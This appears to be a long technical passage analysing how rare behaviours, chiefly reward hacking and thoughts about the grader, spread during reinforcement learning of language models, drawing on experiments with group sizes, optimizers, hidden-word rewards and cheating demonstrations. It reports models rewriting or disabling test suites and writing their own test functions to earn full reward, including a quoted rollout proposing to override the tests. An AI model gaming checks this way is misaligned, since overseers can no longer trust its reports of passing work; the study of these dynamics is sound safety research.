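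It is unclear how much harm the large weights do in practice. Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model with several methods and compared average scores on eight benchmarks. GRPO and Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division, both scored 34.2%. Their own method, which gives every success the same weight and adjusts the weight of failures to balance it, scored 36.6%. Removing the division alone made no difference, so the better score must also depend on how the method balances successes against failures.

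Sudalairaj, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *sGPO*, aim for one success per group because, with division, a success has the most weight when it is the only one. They choose a group size of about 1/p, where p is the question's pass rate, so that the expected number of successes is one. To estimate p, they sample 8 answers to each question before training. They drop questions with a pass rate above 75%, assign groups of 2, 4 or 8 to the rest, and train from easy to hard. They keep only a tenth of the questions with no correct answer in the sample. The method was at least as accurate as a baseline with groups of 8 and used 2.5 to 3.1 times less computation. This saving comes from the whole procedure, and the experiment does not isolate the effect of the 1/p rule.

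The rule is a reasonable compromise for learning a task. At a pass rate of 1%, groups of 100 contain a success 63% of the time, and the expected push per rollout is about 77% of the limit it approaches in very large groups. But the rule depends only on the pass rate, not on how rare a useful thought is. A group needs about 0.69/q rollouts for an even chance of containing a sentence with base rate q. That is about 690 rollouts at a base rate of 0.1%, and 6,900 for the remark about the output format, which has a base rate of 1 in 10,000.

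### Rare successes that a group misses

A group may contain successes but miss the rare kind that involves a particular thought. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, derived how often this happens. If a share p of rollouts pass, including a share τ that pass in the rare way, the probability that a group is informative but contains no rare success is

(1 − τ)^G − (p − τ)^G − (1 − p)^G

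The first term is the chance that no rollout succeeds in the rare way. The other two subtract the chance that every rollout in such a group passes or every rollout fails. Suppose that 25% of rollouts pass, that 1% mention the output format, and that 30% of those that mention it pass, so that τ is 0.003. The probability that a group produces an update without including a rare success is then 37% for groups of 2, 94% for groups of 16 and 46% for groups of 256. It is lower for very small groups because they often produce no update, and for very large groups because they often include a rare success.

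In the one-parameter model, if no response in a group contains the sentence, its probability doesn't change, because the advantages in a group sum to zero. In a real model, training makes the sampled successes more likely, which can lower the probability of successes that weren't sampled. Plyusov and colleagues proved for a simplified policy that the total probability of correct answers can rise while the probability of the unsampled correct ones falls. In a simulation with 128,000 possible answers, 10,000 of them correct, intermediate group sizes lost the most unsampled correct answers.

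They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with several group sizes and measured how many mathematics problems it solved.

| Group size | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 36.4% | 71.1% |
| 8 | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| 16 | 38.4% | 67.5% |
| 32 | 39.2% | 70.1% |

Larger groups improved single-attempt accuracy, but the range of problems the model could solve at all was smallest with groups of 8. Correct solutions that had been unlikely before training also lost the most probability with groups of 8 and 16. The paper attributes the good result for groups of 2 to the model changing slowly, since many groups of that size give no update. But single-attempt accuracy with groups of 2 rose from 10.9% to 36.2%, almost as much as with the other sizes, so the model changed a great deal. The results match the predicted shape, but they come from one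 sweep, and the formula does not predict where the minimum falls in a real model.

As a remedy, Plyusov and colleagues multiply every advantage in a group by (1 − k/G)^γ, where k is the number of successes, G is the group size and γ is usually 0.5. With that γ and a group size of 8, a group with one success keeps 94% of its weight and a group with seven keeps 35%. So the method would barely weaken the push on a thought that produces a lone success on a hard task, but greatly weaken the push on one that appears mainly on easy tasks. At the same group size, it raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts from 64.1% to 70.3%.

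### The puzzle experiment in detail

The chest-and-key experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, published in November 2026, is the most direct test of how group size affects a rare behaviour. Each game contains one to three obstacles such as the chest. On an unchanged obstacle the usual tool still fails on 20% of tries, so the player has to infer from repeated failures that the world has changed and only the other tool will work. If 5% of obstacles have changed, the probability of a change after k failures is

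0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This probability is 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. With only one try left, switching tools is better once it passes about 44%.

The researchers first trained the models on games played by a scripted player that switched with these probabilities. When switching was common in those games, GRPO moved the models towards the better choice after both one failure and two. The probability of switching fell from 22% to 10% after one failure, when switching usually lost, and rose from 56% to 77% after two, when it usually won. This is consistent with a push that depends on the text before a decision.

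To make timely switching rare, they mixed in games by a player that switched only after four failures, which was too late to matter in the later training. Most runs then learned to switch either for none of the nine obstacles tested (138 of 210 runs) or for all nine (53 runs), while 19 learned to switch for some. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on a particular obstacle, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. The researchers suspect that the models use one mechanism to switch after failure on all obstacles, but they have not examined the models' internal activity.

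The take-off curve that they fitted to the 400 runs is

P(take-off) = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D))

D is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches in time and wins. If a single attempt by the base model does so with probability w, each group adds 1 − (1 − w)^G to D. The odds are even when D is about 35.

At a fixed budget of 102,400 attempts, fewer runs took off when groups were large. When the initial games showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs took off with groups of 4, 9 of 10 with groups of 16, 3 of 10 with groups of 64, and 1 of 10 with groups of 256. Models with groups of 256 found the winning switch about as often as those with groups of 4, so the number of successful attempts can't explain the difference.

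The number of distinct problems can't explain the results either. With groups of 256, showing the same 400 problems eight times raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 10 of 10. In another test, with groups of 4, the researchers held the number of groups fixed and varied how often each problem appeared. Six of 10 runs took off when each problem appeared once or 4 times, 8 when it appeared 8 times, and all 10 when it appeared 32 or 64 times. D predicted about 6 throughout. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown sixfold on problems the model had seen eight times, compared with about 2.5-fold on new ones. D misses this growth because it uses the initial probabilities.

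Progress also accumulated within a run. When the researchers spent the whole budget on one run from the base model, it took off in 9 of 10 cases. When they split the same budget into 2, 4 or 8 separate runs from the base model, at least one run took off in 7, 5 and 3 of 10 cases, respectively.

The researchers repeated seven of the tests under twelve changes to the training method, for 910 runs including those with the original method. Under every method, D predicted take-off better than the number of successful attempts or the number of distinct problems did. Lower learning rates and plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient) each raised the required number of groups two- to threefold. Dividing by the standard deviation or adding a strong penalty for moving away from the base model raised it by about half. Model size, from 1.3 to 85 million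 parameters, had no detectable effect. A single fit to all thirteen methods can't yet be extended to new settings, because it failed to predict results for lower learning rates or new model sizes when the researchers left those out of the fit.

OLMo-3-7B, an open model with ordinary pretraining, could not be used for the test because it won only 60% of normal games and lost nearly all the others by taking invalid actions.

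### Why large groups might have failed

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues explain the result by arguing that a second winner in a group adds little, because the group already points towards the new tool. The arithmetic of their update does not support this. They did not divide by the standard deviation in most runs, so k winners in a group of G have a total weight of

k(1 − k/G)

In a group of 256, one winner has a weight of 0.996 and two winners have a total weight of 1.984, so the second adds almost as much as the first. In a group of 4, the total is 0.75 with one winner and 1 with two, so the second adds only a third as much as the first. By this calculation, large groups should have an advantage. When the weights are divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, k winners in a group of size G have a total weight of √(k(G − k)), and in a large group the second winner adds about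 41% as much as the first. This result is closer to the proposed explanation, but it does not apply to most of the runs.

The results may instead depend on how the winners are spread over training steps. With groups of 256, the budget of 102,400 attempts covers 400 problems, and the world has changed in about 20 of them. The move limit allows two failures and a switch in only half of those. A run therefore has about ten groups in which the switch can win, with roughly a dozen winners in each. With groups of 4, a similar total is spread over more than a hundred groups. For ten successful groups, the take-off formula gives a 10% chance, which fits the observed 1 run in 10.

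A dozen winners in one step may not move the model a dozen times as far as one winner. AdamW, the optimizer in most of these runs, dampens a sudden burst by rescaling each weight's step. The runs also used gradient clipping, which scales down any update whose overall length exceeds a limit. GRPO's separate clipping of token probabilities was not active. AdamW's rescaling or gradient clipping could reduce the effect of each additional winner in the same step, even though the group formula gives it nearly full weight.

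The experiments with other methods weaken this explanation but do not rule it out. D remained the best predictor under plain SGD and when the researchers removed gradient clipping, so neither AdamW nor clipping can be the sole cause. But the paper lists these as separate changes, so presumably the SGD runs still used clipping and the runs without clipping still used AdamW. The paper does not report a run with plain SGD and no clipping, which would remove both limits.

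Another control was meant to test whether the number of steps matters. Spreading 1,600 problems, with 256 attempts each, over four times as many steps left the result unchanged at 6 of 10 runs. But winning groups were so rare that almost every one was already the only one in its step. By the same rough calculation, about 37 steps could contain a winning switch in the shorter runs and about 40 in the longer ones. The control therefore can't show whether take-off depends on the number of winning groups or the number of steps that contain one.

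The distinction matters for a rare thought about a grader. If the effect depends on the number of steps, a hundred successes spread over a long run would have more effect than a hundred in a few steps, and group size would matter mainly because it affects how the successes cluster. A developer could then weaken or strengthen the effect by changing the number of prompts in each step, without changing group size.

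The threshold of 35 successful groups is a poor guide when a thought gives only a small advantage. If a remark about the tests raises the pass rate from 25% to 30%, it appears in 35 passing rollouts after about 120 occurrences. The signal-to-noise ratio is then only about 1.25, and it doesn't reach 2 until 300 occurrences.

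## How a rare sentence grows over training steps

The counts so far assume a constant base rate. If the rate can grow, later steps reinforce the sentence more strongly, so it can stay rare for most of a run and then spread quickly. How long it stays rare depends on its base rate and, to a surprising degree, on the optimizer.

### Two growth equations

In the one-parameter model, the expected push on the sentence's log-odds is q(1 − q)Δ. Plain gradient ascent multiplies this by a step size η, so the log-odds change by ηq(1 − q)Δ per training step. The probability changes by q(1 − q) times as much as the log-odds. With t for the number of steps, this gives

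dq/dt = ηq²(1 − q)²Δ ≈ ηq²Δ while q is small

Rarity slows the growth twice. A rare sentence appears in few rollouts, so its log-odds move slowly, and a given change in log-odds adds little to a probability near zero. If q₀ is the base rate at the start of training, the solution for small q is

1/q ≈ 1/q₀ − η∫Δ dt

The last term, the accumulated gap, is the step size times the sum of the reward gaps over all steps so far. The sentence's probability rises sharply when the accumulated gap gets close to 1/q₀.

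The natural policy gradient divides the push by q(1 − q). The log-odds then change by ηΔ per step however rare the sentence is, so

dq/dt = ηq(1 − q)Δ ≈ ηqΔ, and q ≈ q₀ · e^(η∫Δ dt)

Now the sentence needs an accumulated gap of only about ln(1/q₀). *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) derives the general version of this result, in which natural-gradient training follows the replicator equation from evolutionary theory. In that equation, each type's share of a population grows in proportion to both that share and the type's advantage over the average.

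With the factors of 1 − q included, a sentence needs the following accumulated gap to reach half of all rollouts.

| Base rate | Plain gradient | Natural gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 108 | 4.6 |
| 0.01% | 10,017 | 9.2 |

The step sizes of the two methods are not comparable, so values should only be compared within a column. With the step size and gap held fixed, a sentence that is a hundred times rarer needs 93 times as many steps under the plain gradient and twice as many under the natural gradient. Suppose a developer sets each step size so that a sentence with a 1% base rate reaches half of all rollouts after 200 steps. A sentence with the same gap and a 0.01% base rate would then take about 18,500 steps to reach half with the plain gradient and 400 with the natural gradient.

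Under the natural gradient, the sentence's probability doubles at regular intervals, so someone who measured its early growth could extrapolate. Under the plain gradient, the first doubling takes half of the total time, and a sentence that starts at 0.01% is still at only 1% after about 99% of that time.

AdamW, the usual optimizer, follows neither equation exactly. It divides each weight's gradient by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients. Weights in a real network affect many kinds of text, so common text sets this typical size and the rare sentence hardly changes it. The sentence's growth should therefore be closer to the plain-gradient equation. If a weight affected only the sentence, its average gradient would be proportional to qΔ, and the typical size of its gradients would be proportional to σ√q because they are mostly noise. The update would then be proportional to √q,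 and a sentence a hundred times rarer would take about ten times as long to grow.

AdamW's rescaling seems to matter little for average benchmark scores in this kind of training, but it may matter more for rare behaviors. In *Do We Need Adam?*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2026) found that plain SGD, with a much larger learning rate, matched or beat AdamW's average scores in most comparisons on mathematics and programming tasks. They also found that AdamW's scaling factors varied about 22 times less across weights in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning, though smaller gradients overall could explain part of that difference. But benchmark scores mostly reflect common patterns. For the rare switch between tools that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues studied, plain SGD needed two to three times as many winning groups as AdamW.

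Their count of winning groups implies roughly the same scaling with rarity as the plain-gradient equation, even though most of the runs used AdamW. A switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions needed about four times the normal budget for even odds of take-off. By the same count, a switch ten times rarer would need about forty times the normal budget, but they tested only up to eight times.

### The advantage of a head start

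Under the plain gradient, a common thought grows faster than an equally useful rare one. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) analysed a model that chooses among several fixed ways of responding. Way i has probability wᵢ and mean reward rᵢ, and the overall mean reward is R̄. Plain gradient ascent changes its logit at the rate wᵢ(rᵢ − R̄). They proved that if two ways share the highest reward, the more common one keeps increasing its lead. Under the natural gradient, the ratio of their probabilities stays the same.

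Suppose a remark about the user's preferred date format appears in 0.1% of rollouts, a remark about the hidden tests appears in 0.01%, and both raise the pass rate equally. By the growth equations above, when the remark about the date format reaches 10%, the remark about the tests reaches about 1% under the natural gradient but only about 0.011% under the plain gradient. A thought about the grader may therefore stay rare because a more common thought raises the pass rate just as much.

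One of their experiments fits this result. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, to imitate three policies, each of which answered questions dated up to a cutoff year and refused later ones. The policies with cutoffs of 2024, 2025 and 2026 made up 80%, 15% and 5% of the examples. Reinforcement learning on questions from 2025 rewarded the 2025 and 2026 policies equally, yet the model still did poorly on questions from 2026, which only the rarest policy answered. But the test always took the model's most likely next token, so the rarest policy would not have shown up even if its share relative to the 2025 policy had not changed.

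### When the run ends first

A sentence with a real advantage can fail to spread because it never appears or because sampling noise outweighs its effect. The growth equations show that it can also fail because training ends before the sentence becomes common, even if its probability is rising.

In the plain-gradient example with a 0.01% base rate and a wait of 18,500 steps, R1-Zero's 10,400 steps would raise the sentence's rate to only about 0.023%. With a reward gap of 0.05 and 512 rollouts per step, the sentence would have appeared about 780 times, enough that the overall push would almost certainly be upward. Comparing samples of a few thousand rollouts from before and after training would probably show no change.

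*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) shows a similar delay in a simulation with three possible actions. Training first reinforced a common action that was good but not the best. The best action was rare and could gain probability only if training continued after the common one had converged.

The wait can be much longer than 1/q₀ when such a rival exists. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, studied which problem-solving patterns a model uses. On arithmetic and mathematics tasks, training shifted models towards patterns with higher success rates, while the success rate of each pattern sometimes barely changed. They then analysed plain gradient ascent with fixed success rates. If the model's overall accuracy already exceeds the success rate of every pattern except the best, the best pattern takes over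 quickly. If the second-best pattern also beats the overall accuracy, it can grow first and hold the best one back. Their bound on the delay grows faster than exponentially in the ratio

γ = (share of all patterns except the second-best) / (share of the best pattern)

In the paper's example, the best pattern has a share of 5% and γ is 6. If the best pattern had a share of 0.01% and the second-best had 50%, γ would be 5,000 and the upper bound on the delay would be extremely large. The actual delay could be far shorter.

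When a pattern stays rare in real training, it is often hard to tell whether a longer run would have made it common. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes many attempts to make Qwen 3 models, mostly with 8 and 14 billion parameters, learn exploits through reinforcement learning. In the run it shows, measured exploitation grew about five times more slowly than the reward. No feasible run reached a high rate of exploitation unless the prompt asked the model to look for exploits. A longer run might have reached one, but the researchers suspect that these models do not carry a tendency to exploit from one problem to another.

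*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) reports that models trained on an easier set of coding problems cheated less than models trained on the standard set. Extending the runs on the easier problems from 400 to 800 steps barely changed the cheating rate, so those models had already settled at the lower rate.

### A hidden word as a test of rarity

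The most direct measurements of growth from different base rates come from Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026). The company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 100 steps, with a batch size of 128, to write stories about an ancient forest. Each experiment rewarded stories for containing one word that the prompt did not mention. The table shows the step at which half of the stories contained the word. The last two columns give predictions from the growth equations, scaled to fit the result for "forgotten" and assuming the same gap for every word.

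| Word | Base rate | Steps to 50% | Natural gradient | Plain gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 | 18 | 47 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 | 24 | 147 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 | 26 | 218 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 | 29 | 431 |

The natural-gradient equation fits the two most common words well. The rarer words grew more slowly than it predicts, but still far faster than the plain-gradient equation predicts. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and would probably have passed 50% soon afterwards.

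Prime Intellect describes the relation as log-linear above a base rate of about 1%, where each doubling of the base rate saves 3 to 5 steps, and as flattening below 1%. In the table, each doubling between "midnight" and "forgotten" saved about 3 steps, which supports the first claim. Below 1%, however, the relation mostly gets steeper. Each doubling between "ocean" and "midnight" saved about 15 steps, and the single doubling from "Tuesday" to "copper" saved more than 55. Only "copper" and "ocean", which finished one step apart, fit the claim of flattening.

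The low base rates are uncertain. They are all whole multiples of 1/640, which suggests that the company sampled 640 stories and found "Tuesday" in one, "copper" in two and "ocean" in three. One occurrence in 640 is consistent with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%, so even the ranking of the three words by base rate is in doubt. The words also fit the task differently. Training on "copper" barely changed the rest of the stories, while training on "Tuesday" led the model to write a different kind of story, with more iron and rivers and fewer crystals and lanterns. That change may explain part of the delay for "Tuesday".

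The company also concludes that there is "no rarity floor" for such hacks, having found none in its experiments down to about 0.16%. In theory, any pattern with a nonzero probability can grow under a constant positive gap, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) derives that this kind of training cannot create a pattern whose initial probability is zero. But a run of fixed length has a practical floor. If the batch size counts rollouts, a 100-step run produces 12,800 stories, and a word with a base rate of 0.01% would have a 28% chance of never appearing. The rarest switches in the experiment by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fell below such a floor.

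The difficulty of the visible task also changed the timing. In another set of experiments, the model had to write a short text that met up to nine formal requirements, such as using no commas, and the hidden word was "silver".

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
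| Pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the visible score was stuck at one end of its range. Nearly all rollouts then had the same visible score, so almost all the difference in their rewards came from the word. When the visible score could still improve, some of the difference came from that score, and training also reinforced whatever raised it. The last two tasks had similar visible scores but differed by 19 steps, so the smaller differences in the table may be chance. Banning the letter "v", which "silver" contains, made the hack easier to learn. The company says this is because the ban made it harder to improve on the visible task.

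### Cheating examples before reinforcement learning

A developer can also change the base rate by accident. Before reinforcement learning, many developers fine-tune a model on worked solutions from a stronger model. Chen and colleagues proved for their simplified model that such fine-tuning brings the share of each reasoning pattern close to its share in the examples. They proposed this to help a good pattern become common sooner, but it can help a bad pattern just as much.

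*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, March 2026) tested what happens when a few of the examples contain cheating. The task was to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The model returned two files, one with its expression and one with the test that checks it, and could cheat by rewriting either. The reward depended mainly on whether the test passed. A separate check, not used in training, recorded whether the expression was correct.

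The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test. About 1.2% of these, or roughly 190, cheated. Of eight models trained with reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. The researchers fine-tuned the other six on the solutions and then trained them with GRPO, using 8 rollouts per problem. Their cheating rates started near zero, and some began to rise within 100 steps. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated in more than 96% of cases. When the researchers removed the cheating solutions from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fine-tuning data, its cheating rate stayed near zero throughout the same reinforcement learning.

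Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero even with the cheating examples, and Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. So 1% of cheating examples was enough for some models but not for others of similar size.

A follow-up fixed the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating between 5%, 10% and 20%. In three models with about 3 billion parameters, cheating spread latest with the 5% mixture. Llama-3.2-3B eventually reached a cheating rate of about 80% with all three mixtures, as the growth equations would predict if the gap stayed positive. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at 19% with the 5% mixture and at 45% or more with the other two, which the equations do not explain.

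The same experiments suggest that the share of cheating examples matters more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after about 190 cheating examples among 15,599, but reached about 80% after 100 among 2,000. The smaller set contained far fewer honest solutions, so this comparison is not a clean test.

Countdown-Code is closer to the case of a grader-directed sentence than the hidden-word experiments are. In one published rollout, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fails to find an expression and then writes that "we can override the test suite itself to always accept our submitted expression". The o4-mini examples used for fine-tuning included summaries of its reasoning, so fine-tuning could have taught the thought together with the act. The form of the cheating supports this, since the fine-tuned model almost always disabled the test, while a model that learned to cheat through reinforcement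 learning alone always changed the target number. The researchers counted cheating solutions but did not track how often such thoughts appeared.

### Why the initial rate does not fix the onset

The largest set of runs comes from *SimHack*, published in October 2026, which trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on programming problems in 325 runs, with more than 19.3 million rollouts in total. In most runs, the prompt mentioned but did not show a function called run_tests() that would evaluate the solution. A model could write its own version of the function and earn the full reward by passing it. *SimHack* defines onset as the first step where at least half of the rollouts cheated.

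Models with a higher initial cheating rate did not always reach onset earlier. The order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem all changed the timing, even with the same initial model. This is consistent with the growth equations, in which the wait depends on the gap and the step size as well as q₀. The prompt can also affect the timing. In Prime Intellect's experiments, telling the 1B model not to write about metals made "silver" spread at step 41 instead of step 64.

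Runs with identical settings also reached onset at different times. The researchers repeatedly split ten runs of each setting into two groups of five and used the median onset of one group to predict that of the other. The average error was 24%, and for one setting it was 45%. Chance matters most early, when a few extra or missing occurrences change how much every later update shifts the sentence's probability. Once fitted to ten runs of the smaller model, the simulator that gives the paper its name predicted the medians with an average error of 11%.

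Onset came earlier with more rollouts per problem, but the experiment did not isolate the effect of group size. The default was 16 problems per step with 16 rollouts each, or 256 rollouts per step. The largest setting kept 16 problems but used 64 rollouts each, or 1,024 per step. Each step therefore contained about four times as many cheating rollouts, and that higher count would predict an earlier onset even if group size had no effect of its own. The paper also measures onset in steps, so an earlier onset doesn't mean that the model needed fewer rollouts to reach it.

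In one setting, training seems to have ended too soon to observe the onset of cheating. When the researchers lowered the learning rate from 0.00007 to 0.00003, the error in predicted onset was exactly zero for both the simulator and the repeated runs. The paper uses the last training step as the onset for any run that never reaches 50% cheating, so these runs most likely never did. Both growth equations predict a wait about 2.3 times as long at the lower learning rate, and runs of the larger model on this loophole averaged only about 190 steps.

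### From a rewarded hack to a small, indirect gap

All three sets of experiments involve much larger gaps than a thought about the grader would usually have. Prime Intellect rewarded the word itself, so every occurrence raised the score directly. In Countdown-Code and *SimHack*, a successful exploit guaranteed a pass. *SimHack* also turned off the models' reasoning mode, so it measured how exploits spread but not how thoughts do.

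An unrewarded sentence can spread in the same way. In another experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, about half of a model's responses began with "I am Alice" and the other half with "I am Bob". On one type of prompt, the model answered the question after "I am Alice" and refused after "I am Bob". The researchers rewarded only correct answers to prompts of that type, and almost every response came to begin with "I am Alice". But this is a very easy case, because the base rate was near 50%, the gap in reward between the two openings was large, and the researchers had built the model so that the opening words determined what followed.

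A weaker link between a pattern and the reward probably makes the timing harder to predict. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) built six biases into a grader and found that models began to exploit them at very different times. The paper connects these differences to how closely each bias was entangled with the task.

The growth equations give a rough estimate of how much a smaller gap in pass rate would slow growth. Suppose an exploit with a 1% base rate raises the pass rate from 20% to 100% and takes off after 100 steps. A thought that is equally common but raises the pass rate by only 5 points has a gap one-sixteenth as large, so it would take about 1,600 steps. If its base rate were 0.01% instead, it would take about 3,200 steps under the natural gradient and 148,000 under the plain gradient. R1-Zero's run of 10,400 steps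 falls between these figures, so whether a thought this rare would take off in such a run depends on how the optimizer treats rare text.

Both estimates leave out sampling noise, which matters much more for the thought than for the exploit. They also assume that the gap stays at 5 points for thousands of steps, although the model keeps improving at the task and may learn to do without the thought.

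## Competition from other ways to earn reward, and transfer across tasks

As the model improves at a task, a thought about the grader competes with every other way of earning the same reward. The thought can still win if it helps on many tasks and training on one task makes it more common on the others.

### How the gap closes

Suppose again that rollouts pass 30% of the time with the remark about the output format and 25% without it. At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, 9,999 of every 10,000 rollouts lack the remark, so nearly all the practice is at passing without it. If the gap in pass rates halves every 700 steps as a result, its sum over the 10,400 steps of a run like R1-Zero's is about 50, compared with 520 if it stayed at 0.05. Both growth equations depend on this sum, and about 90% of it comes from the first 2,300 steps.

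With the shrinking gap, the extra steps make the direction of the total push less reliable. The signal-to-noise ratio peaks at about 0.5 after 1,300 steps and then falls to about 0.26, because later occurrences add noise but almost no signal. With a constant gap, the ratio is about 2.7 at the end of the run. Once every rollout on the task passes, rewards on that task no longer change the sentence's frequency, so the noise stops too.

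A similar effect appears in much simpler agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained many of them on a second object. If the two objects shared a feature, such as shape, the second object's new colour had much less influence on where the agents went in later tests. The agents could already find the goal by its shape, so learning the colour helped them little. Brown and Young also built a model with a few variables that change by policy gradient, and it predicted the preferences of agents trained on new types of sequence. Models of how thoughts compete in language models have not yet passed a comparable test.

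### Gaps that last

A behaviour can keep its advantage over the average reward if the other ways of earning reward have a lower ceiling. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, includes a model that can fail, solve the task faithfully, or hack. Faithful attempts earn 0.8 on average, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while the hack always earns 1. If hacks are rare at first, plain gradient ascent makes faithful solutions common first, which reduces the hack's advantage over the average from nearly 1 to 0.2. Because the advantage never reaches zero, the hack eventually takes over if training continues. Under either growth equation, the remaining wait is five times as long as it would be with an advantage of 1.

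In this model, a low base rate delays the hack but does not prevent it, and the delay is uncertain. When Geodesic simulated training with small samples and a high learning rate, some runs sampled the hack early and learned it, even from starting points where the exact gradient would have led to the faithful solution by that step. The model covers only one task, and Geodesic presents it as an illustration that still needs testing on language models.

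A limit on rollout length can also maintain a gap. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch on a puzzle in which it replaces groups of letters with single letters until only a target letter remains. In the initial training, the model saw solutions that made one replacement at a time. They then used GRPO, with groups of 4, to reward the model for reaching the target. On 40% of the problems, working one replacement at a time took more than the 256 tokens allowed.

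The model first got better at single replacements. Valid steps that combined several consecutive replacements became more common from around iteration 5,000 and overtook single replacements around iteration 12,500. Single replacements could not solve the longest problems within the limit, however good the model became at them, so combined steps kept their advantage on those problems.

This experiment also shows that a base rate can mislead. Before GRPO, the model solved none of 32 problems on the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After GRPO, it could solve problems at these levels within 16 attempts. The complete strategy was practically absent at the start, but its parts were common enough for training to strengthen and combine them. The combined steps hardly developed when Abdulsalam and colleagues made long sequences of string-shortening replacements rarer in the initial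 training, even though the overall share of these replacements stayed the same.

A thought about the grader could likewise develop from more common reasoning, such as listing the inputs a program should handle. The thought's base rate would then understate its chance of spreading. The study doesn't test this, because all the strategies it examines concern the puzzle itself.

### Meinke's model of reward-seeking

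*Physics of RL* (2026), by Meinke of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, combines the closing gap with transfer across tasks. *Physics of RL* asks when training produces a "reward-seeker", loosely defined as a model that habitually reasons about wanting reward on many tasks and acts accordingly. This is a stronger condition than writing an occasional sentence about the grader. The model sorts each rollout into one of two classes, reward-seeking or not. If q is the share of reward-seeking rollouts, R₁ their mean reward and R₀ the mean reward of the others, the expected reward on a task is

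J = qR₁ + (1 − q)R₀

Meinke calls R₁ the reward-seeking skill and R₀ the local skill, meaning habits that work on one task but may not carry over to another. Both skills can improve to a perfect score, and each improves faster the more rollouts use it. The following equations are a reconstruction from this description, assuming plain gradient ascent on the log-odds of each quantity:

change in log-odds of q = λ_q · q(1 − q)(R₁ − R₀)

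change in log-odds of R₁ = λ₁ · q · R₁(1 − R₁)

change in log-odds of R₀ = λ₀ · (1 − q) · R₀(1 − R₀)

Each λ is a *learnability*, which sets how quickly its quantity responds to training. The first equation is the familiar push q(1 − q)Δ, and the other two describe how the gap changes.

Suppose reward-seeking rollouts pass 80% of the time and the others 50%, the base rate is 1 in 10,000, and every learnability is 1. By the time the local skill has also reached 80%, the accumulated gap is only 0.83, but it would have to reach about 10,000 for the thought to become common. The reward-seeking skill has hardly improved, because so few rollouts practise it. The local skill then overtakes it, the gap becomes negative, and training makes the thought rarer. A large initial advantage on a single task therefore does little to make a very rare thought common.

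This reversal depends on keeping the two skills separate, which Meinke thinks is probably unrealistic. In a suggested alternative, reward-seeking rollouts also benefit from what the model learns locally. A remark about the tests would then lead to better answers as the model got better at programming, and reward-seeking would be easier to reach.

Meinke finds two ways for reward-seeking to beat the local skill on a single task. It may start with a higher mean reward while the local skill improves slowly, or start with no advantage but improve quickly enough to overtake the local skill. In the second case, someone who measured the reward gap at the start of training would find no advantage to reinforce.

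Meinke then adds transfer. Training on one task also changes q, R₁ and R₀ on other tasks, usually by a smaller amount. If all N tasks are alike and each passes on a share c of its changes to every other task, the learnability is multiplied by

1 + c(N − 1)

In the most favourable case, the thought transfers completely across tasks and local skills do not transfer at all. In the example above, a thought with a base rate of 0.01% then needs about 12,000 tasks to take over, while one with a base rate of 1% needs about 120. The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the base rate.

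Meinke also found a roughly straight boundary, both with identical tasks and in simulations where tasks had different starting rates and learnabilities and transferred more to similar tasks. In those simulations, Meinke rescaled the distances between tasks to bring the results into a convenient range, so the slope of the line is more informative than the number of tasks. The general result holds only if reward-seeking helps on average and transfers at least as well as direct skills.

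The straight line also depends on how training treats rare text. Under the natural gradient, the first equation loses its factor q(1 − q), and a thought a hundred times rarer needs only about twice as many tasks. The hidden words in Prime Intellect's runs spread at rates between the two growth equations, so the number of tasks a rare thought needs may rise less steeply than the straight line.

Adding tasks also adds training in this model, because Meinke trains on all of them in parallel until nothing changes. If a developer instead spreads a fixed number of rollouts over more tasks, each task gets less training and the gaps stay open longer. But the thought occurs no more often than before, so the run may still end before the thought spreads.

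### One thought on a thousand tasks

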